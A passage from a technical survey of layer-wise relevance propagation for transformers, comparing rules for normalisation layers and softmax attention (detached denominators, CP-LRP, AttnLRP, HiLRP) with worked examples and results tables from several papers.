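A programmer can implement either version of the detached rule without writing it out, by adding one detach command to each normalisation layer. The predictions stay the same, and ordinary gradient × input then produces the desired relevances. This also avoids the division by x_j − μ, which can be close to zero. In tests by Ali and colleagues, detaching both the denominators and the attention weights cut the average time per explanation from 0.017 to 0.012 seconds, because there was less to differentiate.

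The learned shift β still acts as a bias and can absorb relevance, so detaching conserves relevance only in the core of the layer.

### The derivation in AttnLRP

Achtibat and colleagues (2024) derive the identity rule for the division in AttnLRP, their version of LRP for transformers, from a Taylor expansion of x_i/√(ε + q) at the all-zero vector instead of the actual input. At that point the output is zero, its slope with respect to x_i is 1/√ε, and its slope with respect to every other activation is zero. Only the x_i term remains, so x_i receives all the relevance.

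This expansion is a very poor approximation. With ε = 10⁻⁵ the slope is about 316, so for the input (3, 4) the expansion gives 949 for the first output instead of 0.85. The error cancels because LRP uses only the shares, but Sixt and Landgraf's objection to distant root points still fully applies. The better arguments for the rule are that it conserves relevance and needs no small denominator.

How to treat the mean is a separate choice. In the example above, skipping the whole layer gives relevances of 1 and 0, while treating the mean subtraction as a linear layer, as Ali and colleagues do, gives 1.5 and −0.5. Readers cannot always tell from the label "identity rule" which treatment a program uses. For example, Nishankar and colleagues describe their identity rule for layer normalisation as detaching the denominator, which leaves the mean subtraction in place.

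Both versions leave out the suppression of an output by other activations through the denominator. In RMS normalisation of (3, 4), the first output is 0.85, but it would be 1.41 if the second activation were zero. The second activation therefore lowers the first output by 40% but receives none of that output's relevance. The identity rule has the same drawback in local response normalisation.

### Tests on small transformers

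Ali and colleagues first checked conservation on a transformer that classifies film reviews and on a Graphormer, a transformer for graphs, that recognises MNIST digits cut into irregular patches. They compared each example's score with its total relevance at the input. With the denominators and attention weights detached, the two were close, and they attribute the remaining gaps to biases. With plain gradient × input, the totals for the digits were almost anticorrelated with the scores. Skip connections could explain this, since they can reverse the total's sign, as in the example above.

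The researchers then ran an insertion test, in which a larger area under the curve is better. For text, they started with a sentence of placeholder tokens and restored the original tokens, most relevant first. They also applied the normalisation rule and the attention rule separately, so this test is the most direct evidence about normalisation.

| Dataset | Gradient × input | Attention rule only | Normalisation rule only | Both |
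|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, film reviews | 0.920 | 0.911 | 0.935 | 0.939 |
| SST-2, film reviews | 0.847 | 0.855 | 0.907 | 0.908 |
| BACE, molecules | 0.646 | 0.645 | 0.702 | 0.707 |
| MNIST, digits | 0.942 | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.948 |
| Tweets, emotion | 0.652 | 0.675 | 0.735 | 0.750 |
| Tweets, hate speech | 0.772 | 0.797 | 0.829 | 0.838 |
| Tweets, sentiment | 0.651 | 0.668 | 0.710 | 0.713 |
| MELD, dialogue | 0.591 | 0.594 | 0.632 | 0.635 |
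| Semaine, dialogue | 0.529 | 0.544 | 0.593 | 0.606 |

The normalisation rule alone improved the result on all nine datasets, by 0.049 on average. Both rules together improved it by 0.055, and the attention rule alone by only 0.009. In a second test, which removed the least relevant inputs first and measured how much the output changed, the normalisation rule again helped on every dataset, while the attention rule alone made the result slightly worse on three.

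The paper gives no error bars, but nine improvements out of nine in two tests are unlikely to be due to chance. The comparison supports holding the denominator constant rather than using the full derivative. It does not include the identity rule for layer normalisation, so it leaves open how to treat the mean.

The results on the digits also show that conservation and ranking are only loosely connected. Gradient × input had its most striking failure of conservation there, yet its area was already 0.942, and the normalisation rule raised that area by only 0.005.

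### Larger language models

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* tested explanations on a grammar task in which models chose between the singular and plural form of a verb. Each sentence had at least one misleading noun of the opposite number between the subject and the verb. A good explanation should highlight the subject. The datasets contained about 28,500 sentences each, and the evaluation used only the sentences that the model got right.

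The table shows how often the subject was among the two most relevant tokens. "Gradient size" ranks tokens by the magnitude of the gradient, without multiplying it by the input.

| Model | Random | Gradient size | Gradient × input | LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 8% | 78% | 29% | 69% | 78% |
| BERT large | 8% | 56% | 21% | 56% | 64% |
| GPT-2 small | 28% | 59% | 26% | 74% | 71% |
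| GPT-2 XL | 28% | 58% | 32% | 82% | 78% |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 24% | 28% | 37% | 69% | 88% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 24% | 28% | 38% | 75% | 89% |

Both LRP versions hold the denominator constant, and both did far better than gradient × input in every model, including the Llama models with RMS normalisation. But they also change the rules for attention weights and activation functions, so their advantage does not isolate the effect of the normalisation rule. The gap between the two versions comes from how they handle attention.

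The gradient size method uses the full derivative of every normalisation layer, yet it matched AttnLRP on BERT base. On that model, the full derivative contained useful information about which tokens mattered, and multiplying by the input lost much of it. The collapse shows only that the full derivative is unsuitable for dividing up a score.

### Predicting the effect of an intervention

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) uses the same normalisation rule for a different purpose, to find which parts of a language model produce a behaviour. Activation patching does this by copying a part's activation from one prompt into a run on another prompt and recording how the output changes. Because this requires a separate run for every part, attribution patching instead estimates the effect by multiplying the change in activation by the gradient. RelP replaces the gradient with the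 coefficient by which LRP multiplies an activation to get its relevance.

The test used 100 pairs of prompts in which a model must identify who received an object. For the vectors that skip connections carry from block to block, the correlation with true activation patching rose in all eight models, including from 0.75 to 0.97 in GPT-2 small, from 0.39 to 0.77 in Gemma 2 2B and from 0.23 to 0.55 in Qwen2 7B. For the output of the fully connected layers in GPT-2 large, it rose from 0.006 to 0.956. The gains for attention outputs were mostly smaller, and in GPT-2 small the correlation fell slightly, from 0.979 to 0.962.

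RelP detaches the denominator in both layer and RMS normalisation in every model. It applies no special rule to attention weights, so in the GPT-2 and Pythia models the only other change is the rule for activation functions. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not test the two changes separately, but they mention an earlier diagnosis by co-author Neel Nanda that attribution patching fails on the vectors between blocks largely because of layer normalisation.

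A simple calculation supports this diagnosis. If patching replaces one vector with another of the same root mean square, the denominator of RMS normalisation stays constant and the detached estimate is exact for that layer. For example, replacing (3, 4) with (4, −3) raises the first output by 0.28. The detached estimate of this change is also 0.28, whereas the full derivative gives 1.13. The full derivative is more accurate for very small changes, but patching usually makes large ones.

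This is stronger evidence than a heatmap test because activation patching measures what happens inside the model. But this evidence concerns estimates of change and does not require the relevances to add up to the score.

### When a normalisation layer escapes the rule

Detaching the denominator works only if the program does it in every normalisation layer. In *HiLRP* (2026), Nishankar and colleagues show what can happen otherwise. They studied vision transformers that merge neighbouring patches as the image passes through the network. AttnLRP has no rules for some operations in these models, and a program that applies it anyway falls back on ordinary gradients. The researchers call this the naive extension and compared it with their own method, HiLRP, on 100 images.

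In the table, "pointing" is the share of images whose most relevant pixel lies on the object. The total is the summed relevance at the input divided by the score, so it would be 1 if relevance were conserved.

| Network | Naive: pointing | Naive: total | HiLRP: pointing | HiLRP: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 0.98 | 3.08 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| PVT-v2-b2 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
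| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.35 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.16 |

On four of the five networks, the total fell to 0.00 while the brightest pixel still lay on the object in 80% to 93% of images. The formula for the collapse predicts this, since positive and negative relevances can cancel without removing the peak. The pointing test is also easy to pass. The objects in these photographs are large and central, so even a fixed bright spot in the middle of the image does well.

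A program can miss some normalisation layers without raising an error. The image-model library timm, for example, defines variants of standard normalisation layers that run their own code, so the variants keep their full derivative if a program changes only the standard layer. HiLRP therefore changes each variant separately. An audit then stops the program if any normalisation layer that computes statistics from its input still runs the original code. The program also records the total relevance at each stage of the network, which helps to locate any loss of relevance.

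Nishankar and colleagues also explain cosine similarities, such as CLIP's measure of how well an image matches a caption. Doubling the image's vector doesn't change this similarity, so gradient × input again gives a total of zero, this time at the very start of the backward pass. They therefore detach the lengths of the two vectors, just as they detach the denominator in layer normalisation.

HiLRP's own totals range from 0.13 to 0.77, which is better than zero, but a total of 0.13 leaves 87% of the score unassigned. Nishankar and colleagues claim exact conservation only for the token operations they analyse. They attribute the deviation at the pixels to the γ-rule, which gives positive weights extra influence in the first layers and convolutions. That explanation is incomplete, because the γ-rule as they write it conserves relevance apart from ε. Biases, which their proof excludes, probably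 absorb some of the missing relevance. The comparison also changes the rules for attention and patch merging, so it does not show how much of the improvement comes from normalisation.

### Normalisation over a whole image

HiLRP has no satisfactory rule for MobileViT-v2, a network that combines convolutions with attention. Its normalisation computes one mean and one variance over all positions and channels. Subtracting that mean makes every position depend on every other, so a rule that passes relevance through the mean spreads relevance across the whole image. When layer normalisation is applied to each token separately, such a rule only moves relevance between that token's activations, so the relevance stays at the same place in the image.

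On this network, HiLRP's brightest pixel lay on the object in 86% of images, compared with 95% for the naive extension. Nishankar and colleagues tried holding the mean constant, but this made localisation worse without improving conservation. The lack of improvement makes sense because a constant mean acts as a bias. They left the network out of their conservation results. The identity rule would conserve all relevance and keep it at its original position, but would ignore the influence of distant parts of the image.

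Holding the mean constant is nevertheless a current practice for ordinary layer normalisation. *Playing the network backward* detaches the layer's statistics so that each output depends on only one input, which requires both the mean and the denominator to be constant. In the example with (3, 1), this would give 3 and 0 under the basic rule. The paper uses the αβ-rule, which ignores the negative bias when β = 0 and gives 1 and 0.

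### Rules for single operations

*Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) introduced DynamicLRP, which is designed to avoid missing any layers. It follows the record of elementary operations that PyTorch keeps for computing gradients, rather than recognising whole layers. It has rules for 47 operations, such as addition, multiplication and taking a mean. In 15 models of different kinds, these rules covered 31,440 of 31,465 recorded operations.

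The paper lists layer normalisation as a single operation but gives no formula for its rule. It does not list RMS normalisation. When a model computes RMS normalisation from squares, a mean, a square root and a multiplication, DynamicLRP applies a rule to each of these operations.

Splitting the layer in this way brings back the question of how to treat the denominator. The last operation multiplies x_i by 1/√(ε + q), and both factors depend on the input. If the multiplication rule assigns all relevance to x_i, the result is the identity rule. If it assigns half to each factor, as AttnLRP does for products in attention, half the relevance flows into the calculation of q. For the input (3, 4) with output relevances of 1 and 0, dividing that half in proportion to the squares gives total input relevances of 0.68 and 0.32. The second neuron then receives positive relevance for an output that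 it suppresses. Relevance is still conserved, so checking the totals would not reveal the problem.

In question-answering tests of DynamicLRP, the most relevant token lay within the model's answer in 97.5% of cases for RoBERTa-large, which uses layer normalisation, and in 98.6% for Flan-T5-large, which uses RMS normalisation. Lee and Millan Arias did not vary the treatment of normalisation, so these figures support the method as a whole, not its treatment of normalisation in particular. Coverage measures only whether the program has a rule for each operation, so high coverage does not show that the program propagates relevance sensibly through the denominator.

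## Softmax in attention: held constant or expanded

Attention is the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. At each position, the model computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector from every token. The comparison gives token i a score z_i, which is the dot product of query and key divided by a constant. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the sum of the tokens' value vectors under these weights:

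p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_i′ exp(z_i′)

o = Σ_i p_i v_i

The softmax is a normalisation, since it divides each exponential by the sum of all of them. As with layer normalisation, LRP can either treat the weights as constants or expand the softmax to first order and pass relevance through it. Constants are the clear choice in layer normalisation, where using the full derivative loses almost all of the relevance, but experiments on attention support both options.

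### Holding the weights constant

Ali and colleagues detach the weights, just as they detach the denominator in layer normalisation. The output is then an ordinary weighted sum, and the basic rule gives

R(v_i) = (p_i v_i / o) · R(o)

All the relevance follows the values, and the queries and keys receive none. Later papers call this method CP-LRP, short for conservative propagation.

The reason for detaching is again that gradient × input does not conserve relevance. The output o has a slope of p_i(v_i − o) with respect to score z_i. Multiplying each slope by its score and summing gives the covariance between scores and values under the attention weights. Each score is a product of a query and a key, and gradient × input credits both with the full amount, so the total relevance changes by twice the covariance, multiplied by the derivative of the network's score with respect to o. Ali and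 colleagues expect the covariance to be non-zero in practice because scores and values come from the same tokens.

For example, suppose two tokens have scores of 2.1 and 1, which give weights of about 0.75 and 0.25. Their values are the single numbers 6 and 2, so the output is 4.5 + 0.5 = 5. Let its relevance also be 5. The covariance is about 0.83, so gradient × input gives a total relevance of 6.65 instead of 5. With the weights held constant, the values receive 4.5 and 0.5, which add up to 5.

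### Expanding the softmax

*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) propagates relevance to the queries and keys as well as the values. This requires a rule for products, because p_i and v_i both depend on the input and are multiplied together. Gradient × input assigns the whole product to each factor, which doubles the relevance, so AttnLRP assigns half to each.

Shapley values lead to the same equal split if absent factors count as zero. A product of N factors stays at zero until the last factor arrives, and that factor then gets all the credit. Every factor is last equally often, so each receives 1/N. In attention, AttnLRP first uses the basic rule to divide R(o) among the products p_i v_i and then halves each share:

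R(p_i) = R(v_i) = ½ · (p_i v_i / o) · R(o)

(When the values are vectors, p_i adds up its shares from all their components.) The relevance of the weights must then pass through the softmax:

1. The slope of weight p_j with respect to score z_i is p_j(δ_ij − p_i), with δ_ij as in the layer normalisation formula.
2. Gradient × input multiplies this slope by z_i/p_j, so the message from p_j to z_i is z_i(δ_ij − p_i) · R(p_j).
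3. Adding the messages from all the weights gives

R(z_i) = z_i · (R(p_i) − p_i Σ_j R(p_j))

Finally, the equal split divides the relevance of each score between the query and the key.

In the example, the weights receive relevances of 2.25 and 0.25, a total of 2.5. The first score then receives 2.1 × (2.25 − 0.75 × 2.5) = 0.79, and the second receives 1 × (0.25 − 0.25 × 2.5) = −0.38. The softmax therefore passes on a total of 0.41, out of the 2.5 it received.

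| Rule | Value 1 | Value 2 | Score 1 | Score 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights constant | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Expanded, with equal split | 2.25 | 0.25 | 0.79 | −0.38 | 2.91 |

Achtibat and colleagues treat the missing relevance as absorbed by a bias. They argue that a softmax over N scores outputs 1/N even when every score is zero, so part of its output does not come from its inputs. They also tested two ways of forcing the softmax to conserve relevance, both from earlier methods. One spreads the bias's share equally over the scores, and the other passes each weight's relevance straight to its score. Both can give relevance to a score of zero, and the next step down then divides by that zero. For the language model LLaMa 2-7B on a passage about Mount Everest, these versions produced relevances with magnitudes up to about 10¹⁵. Under AttnLRP and CP-LRP, the values stayed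 between −4 and 4.

AttnLRP needs little extra code. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* shows that one can replace each product with half of itself plus a detached copy of that half, then run gradient × input. This halves each factor's gradient without changing the predictions. The softmax needs no change because its rule is already gradient × input. On two models, this implementation ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as a toolbox that explicitly computes the relevance of every layer.

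### What each option misses

Holding the weights constant hides why the model attended where it did. If both tokens in the example had the same score, the output would be 4 instead of 5, so the preference for the first token adds 1 to the output. However, the query and keys that produced this preference receive no relevance. When a model answers a question about a text, the question may determine which word it copies, and the explanation omits this part of the question's influence. CP-LRP also cannot explain individual neurons in the query and key layers, whereas AttnLRP can.

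Relevance can be lost from position in the same way. *Revisiting LRP* argues that existing LRP methods for transformers overlook positional encoding, which represents each token's place in the sequence, and that this breaks conservation and loses the relevance linked to position. In the Llama models, positional encoding enters only through the queries and keys, so it receives no relevance when the attention weights are held constant.

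The expanded rule can see these influences, but the amount of relevance it passes on is erratic. The total leaving the softmax is half the covariance between scores and values, multiplied by R(o)/o. Three variations on the example show the range:

- If both values are 4, it makes no difference where the model attends. The softmax passes on nothing, and half of the output's relevance is gone.
- If the values are 2 and −4, the output is only 0.5. With a relevance of 0.5, the softmax receives 0.25 and passes on 0.62, about two and a half times as much.
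- If both scores rise by 10, the weights stay the same, but the scores' relevances change from 0.79 and −0.38 to about 4.54 and −4.13. Their total is still 0.41.

The softmax also passes back almost no relevance when one weight is close to 1, because its derivatives are then close to zero. In attention, half of the relevance still flows through the values. A classifier's final softmax has no such second path, so Achtibat and colleagues start propagation from the scores before it.

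### Results in favour of expansion

Achtibat and colleagues compared the two options by removing tokens in two orders, least relevant first and most relevant first, and measuring the area between the resulting curves, the score that Blücher and colleagues recommend. They used 4,000 texts per dataset and removed each token by setting its vector to zero. For question answering, they measured how often the most relevant token lay inside the correct answer.

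CP-LRP and AttnLRP differ in more than attention. LLaMa 2 and Mixtral have gated feed-forward layers, which multiply two activations, and Mixtral has routing layers, which use a softmax to weight several sub-networks. AttnLRP applies its product and softmax rules there too. An ablation introduced the new rules one kind of layer at a time, and higher numbers are better in every column:

| Where the AttnLRP rules apply | LLaMa 2-7B, film reviews | LLaMa 2-7B, Wikipedia | Mixtral 8x7B, questions | Flan-T5-XL, questions |
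|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (CP-LRP) | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Attention | 2.09 | 9.49 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Attention and gated layers | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.78 | no such layers |
| Attention, gated and routing layers | no such layers | no such layers | 0.96 | no such layers |

Changing the attention rules alone helped on all three models. On LLaMa 2 and Mixtral, this change accounts for about half of the total gain, so AttnLRP's main results overstate the benefit of expanding attention. The gains on LLaMa 2 are still many times larger than the standard errors of 0.04 to 0.13 that the paper reports for the complete methods.

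In vision transformers, expanding the softmax instead of holding it constant makes little difference. On 3,200 ImageNet images with the model ViT-B-16, CP-LRP, which holds the softmax constant, scored 2.53 with the ε-rule in the linear layers and 6.06 with the γ-rule. AttnLRP, which expands it, scored 6.19 with the γ-rule. Achtibat and colleagues recommend bypassing the softmax in such models when speed is a priority.

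On the grammar task described earlier, AttnLRP did better than CP-LRP on BERT and Llama but worse on GPT-2. ALTI-Logit, which also holds attention weights constant, outperformed both on GPT-2. It placed the subject among the two most relevant tokens in 87% of sentences for GPT-2 small and 89% for GPT-2 XL. On the Llama models, its rates were 69% and 61%, well below AttnLRP's. *A Close Look* does not explain the difference between model families. Gated layers may be part of the reason, since Llama has them and GPT-2 does not.

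### Agreement with leave-one-out

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses a different standard, leave-one-out, which removes a single token and takes the resulting change in the model's score as that token's importance. This requires a separate run for every token, so a good approximation from a single backward pass would be useful.

They explained BERT models trained on two sets of film reviews, SST (short texts) and IMDB (long texts). To remove a token, they masked it in the attention computation. For each text, they correlated the relevances with the leave-one-out values, then averaged the correlations across texts. The last column of the table again gives the gap between the two removal curves, where higher is better.

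| Dataset | Method | Correlation with leave-one-out | Gap between removal curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| SST | CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| SST | Leave-one-out | 1 | 0.78 |
| IMDB | AttnLRP | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| IMDB | CP-LRP | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| IMDB | Leave-one-out | 1 | 3.14 |

Holding the attention weights constant more than doubled the correlation on SST but made almost no difference on IMDB. You et al. conclude that the softmax rule is a major source of error, but CP-LRP also drops the equal split between weights and values, so the comparison cannot show which of the two changes helped.

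Leave-one-out is also a questionable standard for long texts. On IMDB, its ranking did less than half as well in the removal test as either version of LRP. A long review often expresses the same opinion several times, so deleting one word changes little even if that opinion decides the prediction. A method that agrees closely with leave-one-out would share this weakness.

You et al. also applied the CP-LRP rule to only some of BERT's 12 layers. On SST, using it in layer 10 alone raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.32, and using it in layers 7 to 12 raised it to 0.55, slightly higher than using it in all 12. They report that the gains come mainly from the middle and later layers. The IMDB results do not fit this well, because the correlation peaked at 0.30 with the rule in the first seven to nine layers, and using it only in the last two lowered the correlation to 0.20.

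They propose two reasons why the softmax rule might fail. The first is that equal scores produce uniform attention by default, and LRP then spreads relevance evenly over tokens that have no effect. This does not follow from AttnLRP's formula, which gives a score of zero no relevance. The second, that a first-order expansion is inaccurate for large changes, is more convincing. For example, two scores of 5 with values 6 and 2 give an output of 4. Setting the first score to zero lowers the output by 1.97, but multiplying the slope by the score predicts a fall of 5.

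### The order of multiplication

The equal split also violates implementation invariance. You et al. show this with the product of 2, 3 and 4, which is 24. The factors receive relevances of 6, 6 and 12 if the program multiplies 2 by 3 first, but 12, 6 and 6 if it multiplies 3 by 4 first. Leave-one-out assigns 24 to each factor in both cases, because setting any of them to zero makes the product zero.

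To test the effect on a trained network, they removed the softmax from attention. This left a product of the query, key and value matrices, which can be computed in either order. They trained such a network to 85% accuracy on small MNIST images, then applied AttnLRP to it under each order, using the same weights. The predictions were identical, but the two sets of relevances had a correlation of only 0.79. Their correlations with leave-one-out were 0.07 and −0.07.

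This problem is limited in ordinary transformers, where the softmax sits between the two products and fixes their order. It matters for models with linear attention, which leave out the softmax to save computation. A plain product can be handled simply by treating all three factors as one operation and giving each a third of the relevance, or 8 in the example. For attention, You et al. similarly suggest treating a larger block of the computation as one unit, much as folding merges batch normalisation with its neighbouring layer, but they did not test this.

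### How much relevance survives

When Nishankar and colleagues designed HiLRP for vision transformers, they compared the options by how much relevance each conserved. In their ablation, expanding the softmax kept 29% of the relevance, while holding the weights constant kept 82%. The loss under expansion is expected, since a single attention layer in the example above loses 42%. They chose constant weights as the default for all models.

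On ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, they found that expansion located objects better but more than doubled the conservation error. In their benchmark of 100 images, AttnLRP, which expands the softmax, also located objects better on this model. The most relevant pixel lay on the object in 78% of images for AttnLRP and 70% for HiLRP. On DeiT-B, which has the same architecture but different training, HiLRP did better, with 90% against 84% for AttnLRP. The benchmark compares complete methods, so the attention rule may not be the only cause of the differences.

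Nishankar and colleagues call the expanded version a "contrast-enhanced heuristic" because its relevances do not add up to the model's score. This objection is fair if the user wants to know how much of the score each patch accounts for. It matters less if the user only needs a ranking, because AttnLRP did better in the removal tests on LLaMa 2 even though its softmax rule does not conserve relevance.
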